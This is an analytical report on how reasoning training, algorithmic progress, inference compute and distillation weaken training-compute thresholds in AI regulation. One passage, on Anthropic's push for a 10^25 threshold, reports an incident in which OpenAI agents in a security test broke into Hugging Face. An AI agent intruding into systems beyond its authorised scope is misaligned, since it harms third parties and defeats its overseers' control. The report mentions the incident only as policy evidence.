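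The same exchange shows a problem with measuring compute in operations. Developers can train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chips usually process the 8-bit format about twice as fast, or 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A plain count of operations doesn't distinguish between the two formats, so a company that switches to 8-bit arithmetic could report several times more operations for the same machine time, with no corresponding gain in ability. Anthropic did not specify which format its figure refers to, so Nesov had to guess.

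The disclosure is Anthropic's own account of its models. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, since laboratories normally keep these totals secret, but it also advertises the company's efficiency. The European Commission should be able to check part of it, because the Commission's notification rule should have required Anthropic to report figures for the Claude models between the European and American thresholds.

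### Reinforcement learning and the broken sum

In RL for reasoning, a pretrained model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. The model writes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful ones more probable. The model has already learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and RL teaches it to use that knowledge reliably over long chains of steps, so a modest amount of RL can greatly improve what the model can do.

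Epoch AI, in a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from reasoning training, because o1 also thinks for longer before answering.

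A cleaner example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning (RL) directly to a pretrained model. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. The RL took about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining.

The usual way to calculate a model's training compute is to add pretraining and post-training operations and count them all equally. This did little harm until 2024, because pretraining was typically about a hundred times larger, so the total was in effect a count of pretraining. But with the new methods, researchers could triple post-training compute and gain at least as much ability as from tripling pretraining. For a model with 10^26 operations of pretraining and 10^24 of post-training, tripling pretraining adds 2 × 10^26 operations to the total, while tripling post-training adds 2 × 10^24, a hundredth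 as many.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. Suppose an older model used 10^26 operations for pretraining and 10^24 for post-training. Its total of 1.01 × 10^26 is just over the American threshold. A newer model could match it with 10^25 operations of pretraining and 10^24 of post-training, a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer used nine times as much compute for both stages, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25. The newer model would still be under the threshold, but it should be clearly stronger than the older model, which the law covers. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark, but the newer model would still be stronger if the saving were much smaller.

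RL also depends on compute that the sum leaves out. Some tasks have no simple check, so developers train separate reward models to grade the attempts. OpenAI's researchers attributed much of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to such graders. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, developers used AI models to generate whole practice environments, including tasks, tools and marking schemes. The European guidelines leave reward models out of the legal total, and it is unclear how to count the compute used to build an environment that many later models will use.

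How long RL will need so little compute is disputed, even within Epoch AI's own publications. According to the joint article, RL compute is growing tenfold every three to five months, against four to five times a year for pretraining, and total training compute may become a steadily worse guide to capability if RL keeps its high returns at larger scale. According to the article on GPT-5, growth this fast will end soon. At tenfold every four months, RL compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute catches up with it in under a year. After that, tripling RL compute would take a large part of the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

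OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but it keeps their training compute secret, so the forecast is hard to check. Anthropic's disclosure is the closest available test, and it partly contradicts the forecast. More than a year after Epoch AI's forecast, most new Claude models were still trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including RL. Either Anthropic's RL runs were still far smaller than a large pretraining run, or better methods had reduced the compute used in both stages.

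RL may also have brought a single jump followed by ordinary growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that on three measures, reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times faster than that of other models, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. A legislature could account for a single jump by changing the threshold once, while a faster trend would require repeated changes.

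### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

The second cause is algorithmic progress in general, meaning better data, better architectures and better training procedures. Chinchilla's gain from a better balance of size and data was an early case. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate by relating their ability scores to training compute:

C = k · log F + b

C is a model's ability score, F is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is the gain in ability from more compute when the methods stay the same. The term b represents the quality of the methods. When b rises, a developer can reach the same ability score with less compute.

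The effects of compute and methods are hard to separate because both improved together. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at several sizes, so that only compute varied within a family. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among those that led the field when they came out. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

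With the same k, using ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 points. GPT-5 is 0.56 points above GPT-4.5, so OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to close that gap with compute alone. If GPT-4.5 took around 10^26 operations, that is nearly 3 × 10^27, well beyond even the old trend.

The figure of 6 is uncertain because it depends heavily on k, which differed between model families. The slope from LLaMA gives a rate of 5 times a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Their central rate rose to 9 when they used the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable. They describe their estimates as higher than those of earlier research but broadly consistent with it.

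This rate of 6 already includes gains from RL, because the leading models after September 2024 were reasoning models. Multiplying it by Epoch AI's tenfold saving would count some of the same gains twice. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output. Including them would have made progress look even faster.

More recent evidence suggests that the pace has risen. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most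 of the acceleration to AI models helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

### A 10^26 line after three years

The table applies the published rates to a threshold that stays at 10^26 operations for three years. The third column gives the number of operations a developer would need at the end of that period to reach an ability that took 10^26 at the start.

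| Source of the slope | Fall in compute needed, per year | Operations needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| LLaMA | 5 times | 8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| Average of the three | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

At the average rate, compute requirements fall 216-fold in three years. A developer could then match a model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute while using less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The last row is hard to believe, since it implies that a developer could do this with a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's training compute. The calculation assumes that methods improve equally at every scale, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test that.

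It takes less extrapolation to estimate how capable models trained with 10^26 operations will become as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Over three years that adds up to 0.9 points, the difference between the original GPT-4 and o3. A compute threshold set at the start to catch models slightly better than GPT-4 would, by the end, miss models up to roughly the level of o3. Even at the low end of the range, the gain would be 0.3 points, about three fifths of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

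### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on McCandlish's statement. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change would newly cover more of its models. McCandlish also argued that rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

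As an example, McCandlish argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claim implies that the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know its rivals' training figures. Without a total from OpenAI, the example is suggestive at best.

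A tenfold cut would lower the thresholds in the American laws to Europe's level, but progress in methods would cancel it in 15 months at the average rate, or 20 months at the slowest of the three family rates. California can change its threshold only by passing a new law, so the threshold would probably lag behind the methods most of the time.

Kaplan's forecast poses a bigger problem for compute thresholds. Kaplan wrote that as AI makes research more productive, a developer that put no limit on the speed of its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, reports the claim and Kaplan's reason for it, which is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in ability.

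Anthropic may not keep training its models with less computing. It has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this model will take around 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the American threshold. A developer that can stay at the frontier with small runs still has good reason to do a large one if it has the chips, because better methods help large runs too.

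The forecast also matters for international policy, because some proposals for a slowdown rely on monitoring large computing clusters, on the theory that nobody could train a dangerous model without one. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are very bad news for such plans, and another commenter in the same thread adds that covert projects would be easier than the planners had assumed. Nesov is less alarmed, and guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods Anthropic has developed since then cut the computing needed roughly threefold. Matching Fable 5.0 would still take around 10^26 operations, a very large project to hide.

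### One run or the whole company

Kaplan wrote that compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. On this view, the threshold counts the wrong thing, because a developer reduces the compute needed for the final training run by using a lot of it on research. It also follows that the company able to do the most research will lead.

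In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. It estimates that OpenAI's research compute, including final runs, cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, the year the company released the smaller GPT-5. Both figures derive from press reports, and the second was a projection. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Even $500 million would be a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

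Anthropic's total has grown even faster, by about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed, or $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Anthropic's spending in that one quarter would therefore have paid for about 70 such runs. Part of the money goes to serving customers, but a law based only on the largest single run still covers very little of the company's computing.

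AI companies keep mostly secret how much of their compute goes to research, and to what kind. In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish some figures on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the company's AI research compute and 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters. These are low estimates, because when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. The ratio of experiments to final runs would be more useful for judging thresholds.

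Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, mathematically model the link between a company's compute and its methods. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If spending on compute also produces better methods, these trends imply that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow gains in ability. But Whitfill and colleagues openly assume that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI at an increasing rate on the same hardware. That possibility is close to the one that worries Kaplan, so their result does not establish whether total compute will continue to determine who leads.

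Compute still matters even though METR found that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, because AI researchers run on chips. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A company with more chips can run more agents and test more of their ideas.

The company that spends the most on compute does not always produce the better coding model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic released in 2024. If Anthropic's total compute spending grew fourfold in a year from $433 million, it would have been around $1.7 billion in 2024, about a third of what OpenAI spent on research compute alone.

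The joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers discusses regulating whole organisations as one alternative to counting operations per model. A company-wide total would be harder to reduce by moving work from the final run into research, which the European exceptions currently reward. But it would be little help in deciding which of a company's models needs testing, and a total that included customer use would rank a company with a popular but mediocre chatbot above a small laboratory with a dangerous model. Methods also spread through publications and staff who change jobs, so a smaller company can benefit from research that a larger one paid for.

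## Reasoning models that gain ability from computing spent on each answer

Training totals leave out the computing a finished model uses on each problem, and the same model can be much stronger when it uses more. AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. After training, it had an estimated Elo rating (a scale of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. To reach that rating, it used a search that ran its network many times before each move. Without the search, the network rated 3,055, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025).

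### What a model does with more computing

A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, roughly two operations per active parameter. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, the calculation must fit into those operations. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each step becomes part of its input, so later tokens can build on earlier results. Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to write long chains of these steps, in which the models can also correct mistakes and try other approaches.

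A user can also run a model many times on one problem and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. Automatic tests can check a computer program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. For a legal opinion, the user has to rely on a vote among the answers or a second model that grades them, and either method can pick a wrong answer.

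Tools give a model information as well as computing. A model that can run code gets the error message, and can fix the program and run it again for as long as its budget lasts. Epoch AI notes that o3, the successor to o1, did much better with tools than without, and that Anthropic made its models far better at programming by building Claude Code, a set of tools around them, with no additional training compute.

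This extra computing is tiny compared with training. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the European threshold. A direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A thousand attempts with 30,000 tokens of reasoning each take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 30,000 times as much as the direct answer but less than a millionth of the training compute. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would finish the thousand attempts in about four hours. In practice it would need longer, because memory speed limits chips more when they generate text than when they train.

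### Exchanging training for inference

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated for several techniques how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute on each answer. One case was AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generated many candidate programs for each programming contest problem and submitted a few of them. With ten submissions per problem, a version of the model trained with a tenth of the compute could match a larger one by using about 30 times as much inference compute as the larger model, or about a thousand times as much as the smaller model ordinarily used.

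Applied to the American threshold, the AlphaCode rate means that a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26, which the law covers, for anyone willing to pay 30 times the larger model's running cost. The rate depends heavily on the task, however. Villalobos and Atkinson gave these estimates for models of GPT-4's generation:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute per answer | Saving in training compute |
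|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many allowed attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The top row excludes questions that turn on a specific fact, since longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. The bottom row is the most alarming, but Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in it. They had seen such rates only in programming and formal proofs, and had extrapolated the programming results over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the gains from more samples stopped after a certain number, even with perfect checking. The formula for independent attempts fails in the same way when a model has no chance of solving some problems. Still,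 they named hacking and chip design as important tasks where answers might be easy to check, and hacking is one of the abilities thresholds are supposed to catch.

Developers can also spend more compute on training to reduce the compute needed for each answer, which is why they train small models on so much data. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that if 300 million people each asked for 1,000 tokens a day, a year of answers would use about ten times as much compute as training a model of GPT-3's size. They therefore expected companies with many users to sell versions that use little inference compute, while much stronger versions of the same models remained too expensive to offer widely.

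### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson and co-authors proposed a common unit for improvements of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute, with everything else unchanged, to raise the score by the same amount. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 operations scores 50% on a test, and 65% when it reasons at length. If a larger model of the same design would need to be trained with 4 × 10^25 operations to score 65% without the reasoning, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. The model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain, or 4 × 10^25 operations.

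The tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques is a compute-equivalent gain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the same factor for reasoning models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on two sets of math problems. This factor combines the effects of additional training and longer answers. The 28-fold increase in compute that OpenAI would have needed to get from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 with the old methods is also a compute-equivalent gain, but it covers everything that changed between the two models.

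Compute-equivalent gain is convenient for regulators because it expresses improvements as training compute, the quantity that thresholds are set in. But the gain varies with the test and with the number of tokens the model may use, so a single trained model has a range of effective-compute figures. For some tools the gain has no meaning, because no amount of additional training could give a model what the tool provides, such as this morning's news from a web search.

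### o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning during training, and the other showed it rising with the compute spent on each answer.

The size of the second effect became clear that December, when OpenAI showed results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's work, reports that the small and preview versions of o1 scored between 8% and 13%, o1 scored between 25% and 32% depending on its setting, and o3 scored 76% at its lower setting and 88% at its higher one. At the higher setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, compared with six at the lower setting, and used about 172 times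 as much compute.

Scores rise across the chart's entire 10,000-fold range of compute per puzzle, but the chart as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, because OpenAI also gave o3 more training than o1. Only comparisons within one model do that, and they show smaller gains of 7 points for o1 and 12 for o3. Still, o3's rise from 76% to 88% halved the number of puzzles it failed, with no change to the model.

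### Scores at different token budgets

Ruiloba Portilla, whose work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected published test results and matched them to estimates of training compute. The institute has a stake in the answer, since it proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To reach 70% on GPQA's hardest subset, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed roughly 111,000 output tokens over the whole test, and the best models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla puts the ratio at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't fit the token counts.)

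A smaller model also uses less compute per token. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, the compute for one token is close to the square root of the training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about a third as much for each token. The smaller models may therefore have needed only four or five times as many operations as the larger ones to get the same score.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens for the models released in each half-year, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models generally reached their best scores at larger token counts than older ones, so a limit measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's. Most of these comparisons are between models made by different companies at different times, and newer models tend to use more tokens and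 also be better in other ways.

OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which allow a cleaner comparison. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train, and users can set either to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder problems. If so, inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute on the tasks that worry regulators most, but two models are weak evidence for that conclusion.

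All of these tests have fixed questions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR measured what models can do with money to spend on an open-ended task. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of time for each 1% they cut from the record. It then gave several AI models up to $10,000 per run and calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each, the budget at which the model and a human would achieve the same improvement.

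GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any level of spending. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, and no model's horizon exceeded $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a score at one small budget would not have predicted that only two of the four models would make progress with $10,000.

### METR's explanation for a gap between two measures

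*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index, both of which combine many test results, shows a similar acceleration. Differences in how well models use tokens may also explain this mismatch.

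On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed that a model's test results depend partly on how well it predicts text after pretraining and partly on how effectively it turns additional output tokens into better answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Progress in using tokens can raise scores while pretraining loss barely changes. The balance between the two has differed among OpenAI's models over the years. Because both capability indices let models use tokens flexibly, they reflect either kind of progress, and a steady rise in an index can hide a change in which kind is behind it.

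OpenAI's older models fit this account. GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and o3 is at 0.902, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Kaplan's figures as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Ruiloba Portilla's results give the hypothesis less support, because the gain per additional token did not rise consistently from one half-year to the next. However, those results pool many companies' models, and METR's claim is about OpenAI's. Running successive OpenAI models on the same tests at the same series of token budgets would test the claim better than either set of results does.

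### Ord's argument about thresholds

If inference can stand in for training, a model below a legal threshold can perform like one above it. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The earlier version of the work gives a rule of thumb behind the example:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

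A 10,000-fold increase is four orders of magnitude, so it is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more pretraining, or about 630 times more. The example rounds this up to a thousand.

Ord expects the problem to appear first where someone uses vastly more compute than usual on a few important tasks. A person who wants to build a biological weapon doesn't need to serve millions of customers, and could put all their compute into one set of questions. This would make more models dangerous in that person's hands, including models that anyone can download. Ord thought OpenAI's deep research, a tool based on o3 that writes long reports from web searches, might already outperform a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while falling below that threshold itself.

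In the earlier version, from February 2025, Ord warned that this "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. By October his position was more moderate. He argued that models trained with a lot of compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that use a lot of both, and that the gains from current techniques level off at some point.

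Ruiloba Portilla relies on the same two points to defend thresholds, but overstates how far the token counts contradict Ord's example. If each tenfold saving in training compute takes 14 times more tokens, a thousandfold saving would take about 3,000 times more, which is less than Ord allowed for. The two rates of exchange are broadly similar. The available data cover savings of about tenfold, so it is unclear whether the exchange stops there or continues to a thousandfold. Ord also notes that companies are working to push the plateau further out, and cites o3 as evidence that they can.

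Ord considers three ways to fix the thresholds. Regulators could count deployment compute toward the total, but the current thresholds apply to the model itself, and this change would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer uses it. They could also keep a threshold at 10^26 and add a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. This is workable, but nearly every new model now has such training, so the rule would come close to lowering the threshold to 10^24 for everyone. Finally, they could classify models by test results, assuming that users have large inference budgets.

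### Who can pay for the extra ability

One reply to Ord is that an ability spreads slowly when each answer takes a lot of compute. If a model needs 100 times more compute for each answer, a company with a given number of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The public might then see a powerful system demonstrated well before many people could use it. Stealing the model's parameters would also be less rewarding, because the thief would still have to pay for inference.

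This is reassuring about mass use, but much less so about the few important tasks Ord has in mind. The thousand attempts in the earlier example take one chip a few hours, which costs several dollars at $2 an hour. An attacker with a single target, or any government, can afford far more.

High prices also fall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. For the cost of running one large collection of tests, Ruiloba Portilla calculates a median of 73, or 27 after leaving out an outlier and giving more weight to the better-measured trends. Something that costs 10,000 times the normal price today would fall to the normal price in less than two and a half years at a factor of 50, and in less than three years at 27. Ruiloba Portilla attributes the fall to smaller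 models, more efficient hardware and other improvements in methods, so by 2029 an attacker may need only a newer small model used in an ordinary way.

A developer can also use heavy inference during training rather than for each answer in deployment. Ord describes a loop in which a developer uses it to make a model perform better, trains a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made the loop work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds this route harder to dismiss than heavy inference in deployment, because the cost of generating good reasoning to train on is falling quickly. The European total would count much of the computing in such a loop, because it includes computing used to generate synthetic data.

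### What a threshold and a fixed-budget test would each miss

A training compute threshold treats o3 the same whether it makes six attempts per puzzle or 1,024. It also doesn't trigger testing of the 10^24 FLOP model in Ord's example, which is below every general threshold in force.

Testing models directly solves the second problem but only partly solves the first, because every test limits the resources a model can use. Epoch AI found that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that these limits may be why, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A regulator that relied on a test like WeirdML might have concluded that progress had not sped up.

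The setup around a model matters as much as the number of attempts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, for models in a basic setup and in the best publicly known setups. For January 2026 it forecast 54% with the basic setup and 87% with the best. It predicted that models would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best setups and in January 2028 with the basic one, a difference of nearly two years. Some of the forecasters thought even the higher numbers were too low, because the method did not account for growth in inference compute.

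Testing only at a very large budget has the opposite fault of crediting a model with abilities that almost nobody could afford to use. Scores at several budgets, with the cost of each, would let a regulator assess both the ordinary product and the version a determined user could assemble. They would also show whether performance was still improving at the largest budget tested, in which case the model's limit would remain unknown. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, but the notification duty that brings a model under those rules still starts from its total training compute.

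## DeepSeek and models trained on the output of stronger models

The computing that one company uses to train a model can also improve another company's model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student's training total does not include the computing used to train the teacher. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, which the company released in January 2025 along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers. By late 2026, distillation was also central to an argument about how Chinese companies stay within about half a year of the American frontier with a small fraction of the computing.

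### From teacher to student

The developer chooses a set of questions, and the teacher model writes answers to them, usually with its reasoning. The developer throws out the bad answers and trains the student model on the rest, much as in pretraining but with the teacher's text in place of web pages.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek's set of about 805,000 training examples, three quarters of them in mathematics or programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable ones. It then used two or three passes through the set to train six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

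Fine-tuning the student takes relatively little compute because it uses only the teacher's successful attempts, not the many failed ones that the teacher's reinforcement learning (RL) required. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. Three passes over them with a 32-billion-parameter student take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes more than a thousand times as much. Distillation therefore barely changes the student's total compute, and that total excludes the compute used to train R1, which is about 1,500 times that of the fine-tuning.

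CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers can use distillation to target particular skills by choosing the prompts and how many to use. It also lists ordinary, authorised uses, such as companies making small versions of their own models. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what a student model can do depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the compute available to train it.

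### DeepSeek's totals and the six-million-dollar figure

R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. If both are right, the European threshold falls between two models that scored nearly the same on a competition mathematics test, 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1.

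R1's total may be slightly lower. Outside researchers had estimated that its post-training took about a fifth of the total, but Guo and colleagues later disclosed that R1, its predecessor R1-Zero and the work of making the training examples together used 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, about 5% of the 2.79 million used for V3.

The reported cost of V3, $5.576 million, is those 2.79 million hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, which the compute total in European law also leaves out. R1 added $294,000 on the same basis. Many people nevertheless compared the number with the whole budgets of American companies, which the blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, likens to comparing DeepSeek's spending on apples with OpenAI's spending on food. Nvidia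 lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

DeepSeek's accounts also leave out some computing by other companies. Guo and colleagues write that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers on purpose. V3 may still have learned something from them, and nobody can say how much.

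### How close the students came

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B with RL and no teacher | 32 | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's answers | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
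| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's answers | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

Guo and colleagues write that the students beat the standard instruction-following versions of the same models, but they give no side-by-side scores. The nearest comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from the previous generation, which scored 7.9% on AIME. The distilled version of its successor scored 55.5%, though part of that gain could come from the newer starting model.

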